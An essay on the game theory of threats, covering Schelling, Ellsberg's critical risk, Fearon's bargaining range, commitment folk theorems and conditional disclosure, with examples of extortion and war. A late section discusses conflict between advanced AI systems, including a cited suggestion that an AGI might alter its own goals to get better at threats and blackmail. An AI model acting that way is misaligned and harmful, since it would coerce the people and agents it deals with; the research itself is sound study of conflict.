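# Why rational deterrers sometimes carry out threatened harms

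## Why a credible threat seems never to need carrying out

A threat is a pledge to harm someone who does not do as one wishes. States threaten war, unions threaten strikes, injured parties threaten to sue and blackmailers threaten to publish. Much of the theory of threats comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Here, the coercer is the agent who makes the threat, and the target is the agent who must comply or risk the harm. A deterrer is a coercer who wants the target to refrain from something, such as crossing a border. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) finds that a promise burdens its maker when it works, because the maker must then deliver, whereas a threat burdens its maker when it fails.

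If the target of a threat believes that the harm will follow a refusal, and the harm is worse than giving way, the target gives way and the coercer has nothing to punish. A coercer who expects the target not to believe the threat has little reason to make it. The harm therefore seems never to happen, at least among agents who reason well. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, put it this way: "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." He even denied that a threat could be too large to deter, unless its size made it hard to believe, since a threat large enough to succeed is never carried out. Yet wars, strikes and lawsuits do occur, and it would be surprising if they were all blunders.

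### A harm of 60 that costs 20 to inflict

Suppose a coercer can inflict a harm that would leave the target worse off by 60 units and the coercer worse off by 20. Both know these numbers. The coercer makes a demand, and the target meets it or refuses. The threat is binding because the coercer has arranged, in full view of the target, that the harm will follow if and only if the target refuses.

Such a game can be solved by working backward from its end. A target who refuses loses 60 for certain, so it would pay a demand of 50 or 59 but refuse one of 61. After a refusal, the coercer would inflict the harm and end up 20 worse off than if it had made no demand. Knowing this, the coercer asks for slightly less than 60, collects it, and inflicts nothing. The same reasoning applies to a deterrer, except that a target who complies gives up whatever the forbidden act would have been worth to it.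 A target who would gain 40 by crossing the border does not cross, because it would then lose 60.

These two plans form an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. The payment is on the equilibrium path, meaning it happens with positive probability when everyone plays the equilibrium. The harm is off the path, but the target would pay nothing if the harm weren't possible. Much of the disagreement about threats is about when a harm like this, which influences choices without occurring, is actually carried out.

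If the coercer is not bound to punish a refusal, it can walk away and lose nothing or punish and lose 20, so it walks away. The target foresees this and refuses even a demand of 1. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) reaches the same result in a model where the coercer can carry out the threat only once and cannot commit in advance. If carrying out the threat is costly, the threat extracts no money.

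A threat can be part of an equilibrium even when the target has no reason to believe it. Suppose the unbound coercer demands 50 and plans to punish any refusal, while the target plans to hand over 50 and no more. These plans form an equilibrium because neither agent gains by changing its plan alone. The target would lose 60 instead of 50 by refusing, and the coercer gains nothing by dropping its plan to punish, since the target never refuses. Game theorists exclude such cases with a stricter test called subgame perfection, which requires each agent's plan to be its best choice from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The unbound coercer's plan fails this test because it would lose 20 by punishing a refusal. A bound coercer's plan passes because it has no choice left to make.

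### How a costly threat becomes believable

A threat is credible when the target believes the coercer will carry it out after a refusal. Some threats are credible without any effort. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observes that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, whereas he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. The second kind of threat takes effort to make credible, and so does the threat in the example above.

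Daniel Ellsberg, the strategic analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, took up the problem in a March 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (reprinted as Ellsberg 1968). In the lecture, a victim can resist or comply, and a threatener can accept the result or punish. Since punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, such threats are inherently implausible, and the threatener must overcome this. How convincing the threat must be depends on the stakes. In one of the lecture's cases, retold by the mathematician Casselman in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, a woman handed a New York bank teller a note saying that the glass in front of her held acid and that she had two men in the bank. The teller gave her $3,420 without needing to be certain that she would throw the acid.

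Ellsberg called the probability of punishment at which resisting stops being worthwhile the critical risk. In Casselman's example, a victim loses nothing by resisting successfully, 20 by complying, and 100 if punished. If the chance of punishment is q, a victim who resists loses 100q on average, which exceeds 20 when q is above 1/5. When successful resistance involves no loss, the critical risk is the loss from complying divided by the loss from punishment. In the running example, a demand of 30 works if the target puts the chance of punishment above one half, but a demand of 59 works only if the target puts it above 98%. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, describes a woman who demands $1,000 from someone and can destroy $10,000 of his money at a cost to herself of $500. By Ellsberg's rule, the victim should pay if he thinks there is more than a one in ten chance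 that she will do it. A small demand backed by a large harm can therefore succeed even when the victim thinks the threat will probably not be carried out.

Ellsberg listed four ways to raise the target's estimate of how likely the coercer is to carry out the threat. The coercer can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the target unsure what would be rational for the coercer to do, or appear irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler appeared irrational because he was. To see how a forfeit works, suppose the coercer in the example deposits 25 with a third party and loses the deposit if it doesn't punish a refusal. It still loses 20 by punishing, but it now loses 25 by not punishing, so it will punish, and a target who knows about the deposit will believe the threat.

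Schelling had described the same device for a man buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to him, and he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling noted that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, so the bet works best when the third party is hard to reach. His other devices include staking one's reputation and handing the decision to an agent who is paid a salary to carry out the threat and bears none of the resulting losses. He also borrowed the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law, where it means the final moment at which one party could still prevent a collision. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who has to yield.

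Schelling suggested dividing a threat that is too painful to be believed into a series of smaller ones. A donor government might not dare to end its aid outright, but it could cut the aid a little for each small misuse of funds. If the recipient doubted this at first, he thought a few cuts might persuade it without much damage. Each cut carries out a small threat, so even in Schelling's account a deterrer sometimes has to do harm to be believed.

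A threat can also leave the coercer no choice but to carry it out and still not be credible, because credibility depends on what the target believes. Slantchev illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will contaminate the whole atmosphere if there is any nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, but fails to tell the Americans. He makes the same point about leaders who delegate a decision to a body they cannot overrule. If a foreign government does not believe the constraint is real, it may act in a way that triggers it.

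### Fearon's bargaining range

So far the argument has depended on one side's power to bind itself. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) gave a more general version that doesn't require this power. War is costly, so whatever division of the spoils it produces, both sides would have done better to agree on that division beforehand. War is in this sense inefficient ex post, even when each side expects to gain more from it than it spends. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a settlement they both preferred, as well as why fighting looked attractive.

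In his formula, A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, and x is A's share. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the costs of fighting are cA for A and cB for B. If each side cares only about its average result, fighting is worth p - cA to A and 1 - p - cB to B. A prefers any settlement in which x is above p - cA. B prefers any settlement in which its own share, 1 - x, is above 1 - p - cB, which means x is below p + cB. Both therefore prefer any division between p - cA and p + cB to fighting. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, which is positive whenever fighting costs anything.

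In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100. War costs each side $20, and each has an even chance of winning the full amount. War is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30, even one as lopsided as $31 to $69. If A's chance of winning rises to 80%, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, and both prefer any split that gives A between $60 and $100. The range of such splits has shifted in A's favour but is still $40 wide.

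The same is true in the running example. If the harm goes ahead, the coercer loses 20 and the target loses 60, so both would prefer that the target pay any amount below 60. A coercer with no other way out of the commitment would even be better off paying the target any amount below 20 than carrying out the punishment. Schelling similarly noted that once a threat has failed, it no longer serves to deter, and both parties have an interest in undoing the commitment before the harm occurs. But different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes, and the parties may be unable to cooperate on any of them.

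Fearon's result needs three assumptions. First, the sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory. If each is sure that it will win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. Fearon argues, however, that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so such a disagreement suggests that one side knows something the other does not. Second, the sides must not enjoy gambling. Third, the stake must be divisible. Two princes cannot both sit on the Spanish throne, but side payments or lotteries can get around this kind of problem. Fearon reports that Mafia families have avoided wars among themselves by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

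That leaves him with two main explanations for war between rational states. One is that a side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, in which a settlement both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later have reason to break it. The formula proves that better deals exist, but most of the dispute about rational threats is over whether the two sides will find one and keep to it.

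### Credibility, success and suffering

A threat is credible if the target believes it and successful if the target complies. A bluff can therefore be credible, and may succeed, even though the coercer would never have carried it out. Even a fully credible threat can fail. If the coercer in the example wrongly thinks the target would lose 80 from the harm, it may demand 75. The target believes the threat but refuses, because it would rather lose 60 than 75.

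Shavell and Spier describe a case in which a fully credible threat fails. Suppose that the coercer gains from inflicting the harm instead of losing 20, and that nothing binds it to spare a target who pays. In a game with a fixed last period, the target has no assurance that paying will spare it, because the coercer will do the harm anyway. In equilibrium, the target therefore pays nothing and the coercer carries out the threat. If the game has no fixed end, a stream of payments becomes possible, because the prospect of the next payment restrains the coercer. Slantchev notes another weakness of automatic threats. A warning system sensitive enough to detect every real attack will sometimes react to an innocent event, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. The harm then falls on a target who believed the threat and complied with it.

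The execution rate is the share of threats that end with the harm being inflicted. The rate alone does not measure suffering. Expected harm per threat is the execution rate multiplied by the average harm done when a coercer carries out a threat. If 5 in every 100 threats like the one in the example are carried out, the expected harm is 3 per threat. If a coercer threatens a harm of 6,000 and carries it out once in 100 times, the expected harm is 60, which is twenty times as much at a fifth of the rate. Schelling remarked that no believed threat is too large to deter, but making a threat larger adds no expected harm only if the execution rate is exactly zero. At any other rate, a larger threat may fail less often and still cause more suffering.

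Theorists disagree about how far above zero the rate would stay among highly rational agents:

- Such agents would nearly always find a settlement in the bargaining range, so they would almost never carry out a threat.
- Private information makes it rational to press demands that the other side may refuse, and some threats fail as a result.
- A coercer who expects more disputes will sometimes inflict harm to keep its later threats believable, much as Schelling's insurance company goes to court to protect its reputation.
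- Conflict comes from too little power to commit, which leaves good settlements unenforceable, or from too much, which lets both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands.
- Targets who refuse on principle take away the reason for threatening them, or else, if coercers commit themselves anyway, bring the harm on themselves.

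## The case that highly rational agents would settle instead

Fearon's formula shows that when fighting harms both sides, both would prefer some settlement to fighting. On the optimistic view, highly rational agents would reach such a settlement. Human negotiators often fail to settle because they cannot prove what they know, or because the other side cannot rely on their promises. Agents who could overcome both problems would have little reason to inflict a harm that also hurts them, so in equilibrium they would not carry out their threats.

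### Agreeing on who would win

Two sides that are each sure of victory have no bargaining range. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational agents cannot knowingly disagree like this if they share a prior, meaning the probabilities they would assign before learning any private information. Their current estimates must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

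A small example shows how agreement comes about. There are four equally likely situations, and A would win a war in situations 1 and 4 but lose it in 2 and 3. A's spies can tell it whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. B's spies can tell it only whether the situation is 4. Each side knows what the other's spies can find out. If the situation is 1, A puts its chance of winning at 1/2, while B puts its own at 2/3. If they dispute $100 and war would cost each of them $5, war is worth $45 to A and about $62 to B, so no split of the $100 satisfies both.

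Now they take turns announcing their estimates of A's chance of winning. A says 1/2, and B learns nothing from this because A would say 1/2 in every situation. B says 1/3, which rules out situation 4. A already knew it wasn't 4, so it says 1/2 again. But if A's spies had reported that the situation was 3 or 4, A would now know that it was 3 and would say 0. B concludes that the situation is 1 or 2 and raises its estimate to 1/2. War is now worth $45 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $45.

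The announcements have to be honest, and a side that wants a larger share has a reason to exaggerate. The sides also need a common prior, and theorists disagree about whether rational agents must have one. Aumann argued that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that preferences are personal but not that probabilities are. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, doubt that the usual reasons for assuming players all know the model they are in also justify assuming they have a prior.

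Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, defends common priors by asking where priors come from. Suppose a woman is more optimistic than her sister only because of a gene. Each sister was equally likely to inherit it, and inheriting it had nothing to do with whether optimism was warranted, so it seems irrational for her to stay more optimistic. Hanson therefore requires an agent's prior to match what it would get by starting from its beliefs about how priors arise and updating on the priors everyone actually received. An agent can then keep an unusual prior only if it believes that the process behind its own prior tracked the truth better than the processes behind other people's.

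This makes disagreement harder to justify, but it doesn't rule it out. Two general staffs could each believe that their own tradition produces better judgement. But *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the idea that without common priors "anything can happen", and in bargaining the disagreement has to be large to prevent a settlement. In Fearon's example, where war costs each side $20 and the stake is $100, some split satisfies both sides unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%. That threshold rises as war becomes more expensive.

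### How silence gives a weak side away

Exaggeration matters less when a side can prove its claims. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately described how the possibility of proof can lead people to reveal all their private information, a process known as unraveling. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies the argument to agents who might fight. The strongest agents reveal their strength because weaker opponents will then give in. The next strongest then have nothing to gain from hiding, because others already know that a silent agent is not one of the strongest.

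Suppose B threatens war unless A gives it an acceptable share of $100, and war would cost each side $20. B is weak, middling or strong, with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of winning, and A thinks the three equally likely. A offers one dollar for each percentage point in its estimate of B's chance of winning. If B can't prove how strong it is, A offers $50. A weak or middling B accepts, but a strong B expects $60 from war and fights instead, so one threat in three ends in war.

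Now suppose B can prove its strength by admitting inspectors. A strong B does so and gets $80. A B that refuses inspection must then be weak or middling, so A lowers its offer to a B that refuses to $35. A middling B can get $50 by proving its strength, so it also admits inspectors. That leaves only a weak B, which A can offer $20 whether or not it admits inspectors. A weak B accepts because war is worth nothing to it. A therefore learns B's type in every case, and the two sides settle without fighting.

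*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) collects several reasons why unraveling can fail. If A isn't sure that B can prove its strength, B's silence may not be a sign of weakness. Proof may also be costly. And A might be less generous than in the example. Once it knew B's strength, it could offer just over what war is worth to B ($60, $30 or nothing), and B would gain almost nothing from the inspection. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like this, in which the side that learns the other's type takes the whole surplus. In some equilibria, the side with the evidence is worse off than if it could not disclose it.

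Disclosure can also reveal too much. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from earlier work on war, a country has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who measure its strength will also learn which. Suppose a surprise attack on the right place would gain A $10 and cost B $30, while an attack on the wrong place would cost A $15. A would lose $2.50 on average by guessing, so it attacks only after an inspection. A strong B that admits inspectors therefore ends up with $50 ($80 less the $30). It can get $60 by keeping them out and fighting, so it fights, even though it could have proved exactly how strong it was.

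### Commitments that depend on other commitments

A side that can prove what it knows may still break a bargain. Each side would therefore like to bind itself on condition that the other does the same, but such conditions can be circular. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by letting each commitment depend on the other side's commitment (the text of the advertisement) rather than on the resulting action (the price).

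A divorce illustrates the idea. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only if the other lawyer is also flexible, or a tough one, who never cooperates. If both hire flexible lawyers, neither spouse gains by switching to a tough one, because the other spouse's lawyer would then stop cooperating. The two sides therefore cooperate in a single encounter, even without the prospect of future dealings.

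In a harder case from the same paper, two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, each gets 0. Fighting is the better choice whatever the other player does, so both fight and get 2, although they could average 5 each by drawing lots to decide who relinquishes.

Kalai and colleagues let each player submit a commitment with three parts: a proposed lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the proposed lotteries match, a mechanism adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to make the draw. If they differ, both players take their fallback actions. Suppose both propose an even lottery, pick their numbers at random and name fighting as the fallback. Neither player can tilt the draw, because the other's random number leaves every result equally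 likely. A player who proposes anything else gets at most 2 instead of an average of 5. Both therefore stick to the lottery, and the fight they threatened never happens.

The general theorem is that, for any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a set of voluntary commitments under which a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. An outcome qualifies if the players could reach it together, by lottery if necessary, and if it gives each of them at least as much as that player could secure against an opponent trying to hold its payoff down. This includes every efficient outcome that meets that minimum. Results of this kind are called "folk theorems" and are more familiar from games that the same players repeat many times, but this one doesn't require repetition.

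The paper describes its commitments as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code to each other, which they may find impractical.

### Disclosure in exchange for an agreement

The theorem assumes that both players know each other's payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends it to players with private information, but only for outcomes that are incentive compatible, meaning that no player would gain by posing as a different type. Sometimes no efficient outcome is incentive compatible, as Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in a well-known result on bargaining between parties with private information.

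DiGiovanni and Clifton remove this restriction by making disclosure conditional as well. Each player submits a device that examines the other players' devices and determines what the player does and who learns the player's private information. If all the devices match the agreed set, the players disclose everything to one another and carry out the agreement. If one player submits something else, the others tell that player nothing and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that every efficient outcome can be an equilibrium under this arrangement, provided each type of each player gets at least as much as it could while the others punish it.

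In the earlier example of the country with the weak point, B's device can be set to admit the inspectors only if A's device will pay according to B's strength and never attack the weak point. If A submits any other device, B stays silent and fights. Under the agreement, A keeps $20, $50 or $80, depending on how strong B is, for an average of $50. If B fights, A averages $30. A strong B gets $80 instead of the $60 it would expect from war. A weak B gets $20, although an uninformed A would have offered it $50, and it accepts because A's device would otherwise fight. This settlement therefore also depends on threats, but nobody has to carry them out as long as the devices match.

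The assumptions are demanding. Disclosure must be verifiable, so that no player can pass itself off as another type. Players must be able to read and rely on each other's commitments, and they need a trustworthy source of shared randomness. They also need a common prior over each other's types, so the dispute about whether rational agents share priors matters here too. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough, and they present the result as an ideal standard.

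DiGiovanni and Clifton do show how computer programs could come closer to it. An earlier design cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a trivial difference in the code leads to punishment. They build instead on a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise does whatever the other program would do when facing it. That small chance keeps the programs from simulating each other forever, but it also lets a player gain slightly by departing from the agreement. The gain is at most u((1 - ε)^-2 - 1), where u is the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 if u is 100 and ε is 1%. Even this idealized program has a small chance of punishing some players who would have cooperated.

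Reading another agent's code could expose that agent's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other fully but report only what the agents' devices have agreed to reveal. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it.

### Drawing lots for an indivisible stake

Lotteries, which Fearon mentioned as a way around indivisible stakes, divide the chance of winning instead of the prize. If two countries disputed a holy site with the same numbers as in his $100 example, war would be worth $30 to each and a coin toss would be worth $50. If one side were stronger and had, say, an 80% chance of winning a war, they could give it an 80% chance in the lottery. The stronger side would then have the same chance of getting the site as it had in war, without paying for the war.

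Clifton points out that the loser has no reason to accept the result unless it committed itself before the draw. In the example, the losing country holds nothing and could still expect $30 from fighting. A lottery therefore solves the problem of an indivisible stake only for agents who can commit to accepting the result.

Sometimes the payoffs alone give both sides a reason to keep an agreement. Kalai and colleagues consider two people who both want a single item, such as custody of a child. The one who insists gets 3 and the one who yields gets 2, but if both insist or both yield, nobody gets the item and both get 0. They can sign a contract under which each submits the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. The first person gets the item if the numbers match, and the second gets it if they don't. By choosing at random, either can guarantee an average of 2.5 without trusting the other or hiring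 a mediator. The loser yields willingly, because 2 is better than 0. If the loser would rather fight than yield, as a country might over a holy site, the agreement needs a stronger commitment.

### When rational agents still fight

Clifton's essay lists the ways agents who maximize expected utility can still end up in a conflict that leaves all of them worse off than some alternative. Clifton argues informally that the list is complete. The essay is part of a series, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022).

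| Cause | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A side cannot or will not disclose private information | A strong country keeps inspectors away from its weak point | Disclosure conditional on an agreement |
| A side cannot commit to a settlement | A country attacks a rival that will soon be stronger | Binding conditional commitments |
| The stake is indivisible and the sides cannot randomize | Two countries fight over a holy site | A binding lottery |
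| The agents coordinate on a poor equilibrium | Two hunters chase hares alone when together they could catch a stag | Agreement on the better equilibrium |
| The agents miscoordinate | Two drivers race toward each other, each expecting the other to swerve | Knowledge of what the other will do |
| An agent fears that its counterpart punishes cooperators | A player refuses to cooperate with anyone | Confidence that cooperation is safe |

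The first three rows cover every game in which all the equilibria are inefficient, and the results on disclosure, commitment and lotteries address exactly these games. In the next two rows, an efficient equilibrium may be available but the agents don't play it. Clifton thinks that agents who coordinate would seldom choose a poor equilibrium, and considers the last row implausible.

The list leaves out agents who do not find conflict costly. A purely spiteful agent values the other side's losses for their own sake, and an unforgiving one would rather punish forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. Clifton considers these extremes unlikely, but milder versions shrink the bargaining range. If each side in Fearon's example counts every dollar the other receives as a 50-cent loss, the range for A's share shrinks from $30–$70 to about $43–$57. If each counts it as a full dollar's loss, only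 an even split is left, and both sides are indifferent between that and war. Rational agents can have spiteful aims, so rationality alone does not prevent this.

### Whether advanced AI systems would cooperate better

The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems would be extremely good at cooperating with one another. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Clifton explains why this might be so. Unlike most human negotiators, an AI system could let others inspect copies of it until they understood its commitments. Two systems could also make a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

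The same abilities would also help an agent make threats. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI might change its own goals, and make them partly observable, to get better at bargaining, making promises and threats, and practising or resisting blackmail. A target that can see that its opponent wants to punish refusals has good reason to believe the threat.

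Clifton gives three reasons why even AGIs might fail to use disclosure and commitment to avoid conflict. First, they may face pressure to act early, because building a more transparent successor may take time and a system that stops to do so may fall behind a rival. Second, AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can examine an opponent's inner workings or design a successor. During that period, they might handle private information and commitments little better than humans do. Third, some facts may be too complex to verify. If a large civilization's willingness to fight depends on how it would respond in many possible situations, the only way to determine that willingness may be to run resource-intensive simulations of the civilization, and others may be unable to check that it has disclosed the truth.

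The first two reasons apply mainly to a period of transition, so they are weak evidence of how often fully developed agents would carry out threats. The third could last indefinitely, although nobody has shown how much of an advanced agent's willingness to fight would remain hidden. During the transition, a greater ability to commit could make things worse. Clifton warns that more credible commitments might encourage agents to make threats more often and increase overall losses, and cites the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal modelling in support. The theorems apply to agents whose abilities are already sufficient, so they do not show that each step toward those abilities reduces conflict.

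### Having a good equilibrium and playing it

Clifton notes that Fearon assumed agents will coordinate on an efficient equilibrium if there is one. Clifton's own essay assumes only that each agent maximizes its expected utility given its beliefs, and such agents need not be in equilibrium. The main gap in the optimistic argument is that proving an efficient equilibrium exists does not prove that agents will play it.

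The fight-or-relinquish game shows the gap. An even lottery over who fights is an equilibrium, but so is a 60–40 lottery favouring either player, which gives the favoured player 6 on average and the other 4. If each player proposes the 60–40 lottery that favours itself, the proposals don't match, so both fallback actions take effect, and both players fight and get 2. This can happen even though both have flawless commitment devices and neither has private information about its payoffs. Mutual fighting is also an equilibrium of the commitment game, so the theorem alone gives no reason to expect a low execution rate.

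Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require "a high degree of coordination". They compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in a real estate office full of contracts, where a sale takes effect only if both sign the same one. It is hard to see how the two would manage this without communicating, but they are fairly likely to succeed if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. DiGiovanni and Clifton also note that several efficient agreements may each seem fair, so the agents need either to settle on one in advance or to be flexible about which they accept.

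Talking works less well when one side gains by committing before the conversation starts. Clifton points out that even agents who are very good at disclosing information and binding themselves will sometimes have to commit without knowing what the others have committed to, and their commitments may be incompatible. He suggests that agents could agree to try a second round of bargaining if their first commitments clash, and a third if necessary. Safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, are another possible safeguard. Both have to be in place before the commitments clash.

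## The case that private information makes some threats fail

A target that can prove what it knows can often avoid a fight by doing so. But it may have no way to prove how much it wants to do something, or how much a harm would hurt. The coercer must then choose its threat without knowing what would make the target give way. If the coercer guesses wrong, the target refuses despite being certain that the harm will follow. The coercer then carries out the threat, though both sides may have reasoned well.

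### A prohibition that one target in five ignores

Suppose, as an illustration, that a deterrer forbids some act and will certainly punish anyone who commits it. The punishment costs the target 80. Only the target knows how much it would gain from the act, and the deterrer thinks every figure from 0 to 100 equally likely. A target that would gain 50 refrains, because acting would leave it 30 worse off. A target that would gain 90 acts, takes the punishment and still comes out 10 ahead. The threat therefore stops four targets in five, and the deterrer punishes the other 20%. (A heavier punishment would deter more of them, but it would hurt the rest more.)

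The punishment is wasteful. Suppose the act costs the deterrer 50 and punishing it costs another 20. The target that would gain 90 would refrain in return for a payment of 11, and the deterrer would much rather pay 11 than lose 70. But the deterrer can't tell which targets need paying. If it offers money to strongly tempted targets, even those that would have refrained for nothing will claim to be strongly tempted.

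The deterrer could instead pay everyone who refrains. With 100 targets, it would have to pay each of them 20 to stop them all, or 2,000 in total. If it pays nothing, 20 of them act, which costs it only 1,400. A payment of 10 would halve the number who act, but it would cost 1,600 in total, 900 of it in payments and 700 in damage and punishment. If each act cost the deterrer 80 instead of 50, the payment of 10 would be worth making, but the deterrer would still have to punish 10 of the 100 targets.

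Selling permission would work better than paying targets to hold back. If permission costs 79, only targets that would gain more than 79 have a reason to buy it, so nobody profits by pretending to be tempted. Those targets then pay instead of being punished. The 20% figure therefore applies only when the deterrer cannot or will not sell exemptions. A landowner can sell permits to people who want to fish in his lake, but a state is unlikely to sell its neighbour permission to invade.

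### A demand that some targets refuse

A coercer that wants money can choose how much to demand. As a second example, suppose the harm would cost the target an amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and only the target knows its own loss. The coercer has committed itself to punishing a refusal, and doing so would cost it 20. The target pays if the demand is smaller than its loss and refuses if the demand is larger.

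If 100 such targets have losses spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the coercer demands 30, the 30 targets with the smallest losses refuse and the other 70 pay. If the coercer asked for 31 instead, it would collect one more unit from each of about 70 targets, but it would lose a payment of 30 from one target and spend 20 on punishing it. The gain of about 70 exceeds the loss of 50, so the coercer should ask for more. At 40, the gain and the loss are both 60, so 40 is the best demand. Sixty targets pay, and the coercer carries out its threat against the other 40.

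The coercer may know that the harm would cost any target at least some amount L. If losses are uniform on L to 100, a demand of d, where d is at least L, earns the coercer on average

[d(100 - d) - 20(d - L)] / (100 - L).

This is highest at d = 40 when L is 40 or less, and the execution rate is then (40 - L)/(100 - L). When L is above 40, the best demand is L itself, which every target pays.

| Smallest possible loss (L) | Best demand | Execution rate | Average loss of targets harmed | Expected harm to the target per threat |
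|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40% | 20 | 8 |
| 20 | 40 | 25% | 30 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 0% | none harmed | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 0% | none harmed | 0 |

The targets that fear the harm most give in, so the threat is carried out against those that mind it least. When L rises from 0 to 20, the execution rate falls by more than a third, but expected harm barely changes because the targets that still refuse lose more when the threat is carried out.

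Each target that refuses would have accepted a smaller demand. One that loses 30 from the harm would have given up 29 to avoid it, and both sides would have been better off. But the coercer can't demand less only from targets that would lose little, because every target would then claim to be one of them. If L is zero, any demand above zero will lead some targets to refuse.

A coercer can avoid refusals without knowing the target's exact loss. If losses are uniformly distributed between L and an upper limit U, and U is no more than 2L + 20, the coercer's best demand is one that every target will meet. In this example, a coercer that can estimate the loss to within a factor of two never has to punish anyone, and highly capable agents might often be able to estimate it that closely.

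A few unusual targets can still cause threats to fail. Suppose that 95 targets in 100 would lose 100 from the harm and the other five would lose only 10. A demand of 99 earns the coercer an average of about 93 per target, while a demand of 9, which every target would pay, earns it 9. So it demands 99 and punishes the five who refuse. Better information lowers the execution rate in these examples, but doesn't always bring it to zero.

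### War when only the costs are unknown

Fearon found the same trade-off in a model of war. State A seizes a share x of some territory, and state B either accepts this or fights. A's chance of winning a war is p and the two sides' costs are cA and cB, as in his bargaining-range formula, but now only B knows cB. B fights if cB is less than x - p, so A has to weigh the gain from a larger seizure against the greater risk of war.

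If H(z) is the probability that B's cost is below z, A's average payoff is

H(x - p)(p - cA) + (1 - H(x - p))x.

The first part is what A gets from war and the second is what it gets from B's acceptance, each weighted by its probability. Fearon proves in his Claim 2 that A makes the safe demand, x = p, only if its own cost of war, cA, is high enough. Otherwise, A's best demand carries some risk of war. The proof assumes that B's cost could be arbitrarily close to zero and that the hazard rate never falls as the demand rises. The second assumption roughly means that, as the demand rises, a B that would accept the current demand never becomes less likely to fight over a slightly larger one.

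In Fearon's $100 example, where each side has even odds of winning a war that costs it $20, A could take just under $70 if it knew B's cost. If A instead thinks B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, its best demand is $60. B then fights if its cost is below $10, which happens a quarter of the time. A averages $52.50, more than the $50 it could get without risking war. If war cost A $40, it would demand only $50.

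In Fearon's model, two nations sometimes fight even though they agree completely about their relative strength, because one doesn't know how much the other minds fighting. By contrast, the historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength.

The tendency for harm to fall on those that mind it least doesn't depend on the details of this model. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove that when the sides' costs of war are the only private information, a side with higher costs is never more likely to end up at war than it would be with lower costs. This holds in every equilibrium of every bargaining game that ends in either a settlement or war. The result can change if the sides have other ways to hurt each other. Schram, in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, allows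 for sanctions, airstrikes and cyberattacks, and identifies conditions under which a side that is more willing to fight is less likely to end up at war.

### Why A cannot simply ask

A would do better if it could ask B what B would fight over and believe the answer. Fearon therefore lets B announce anything it likes before A moves, at no cost to either side. Suppose one announcement would persuade A to take $55 instead of $60. B would make that announcement whatever war would cost it, so A would learn nothing from it and would still take $60.

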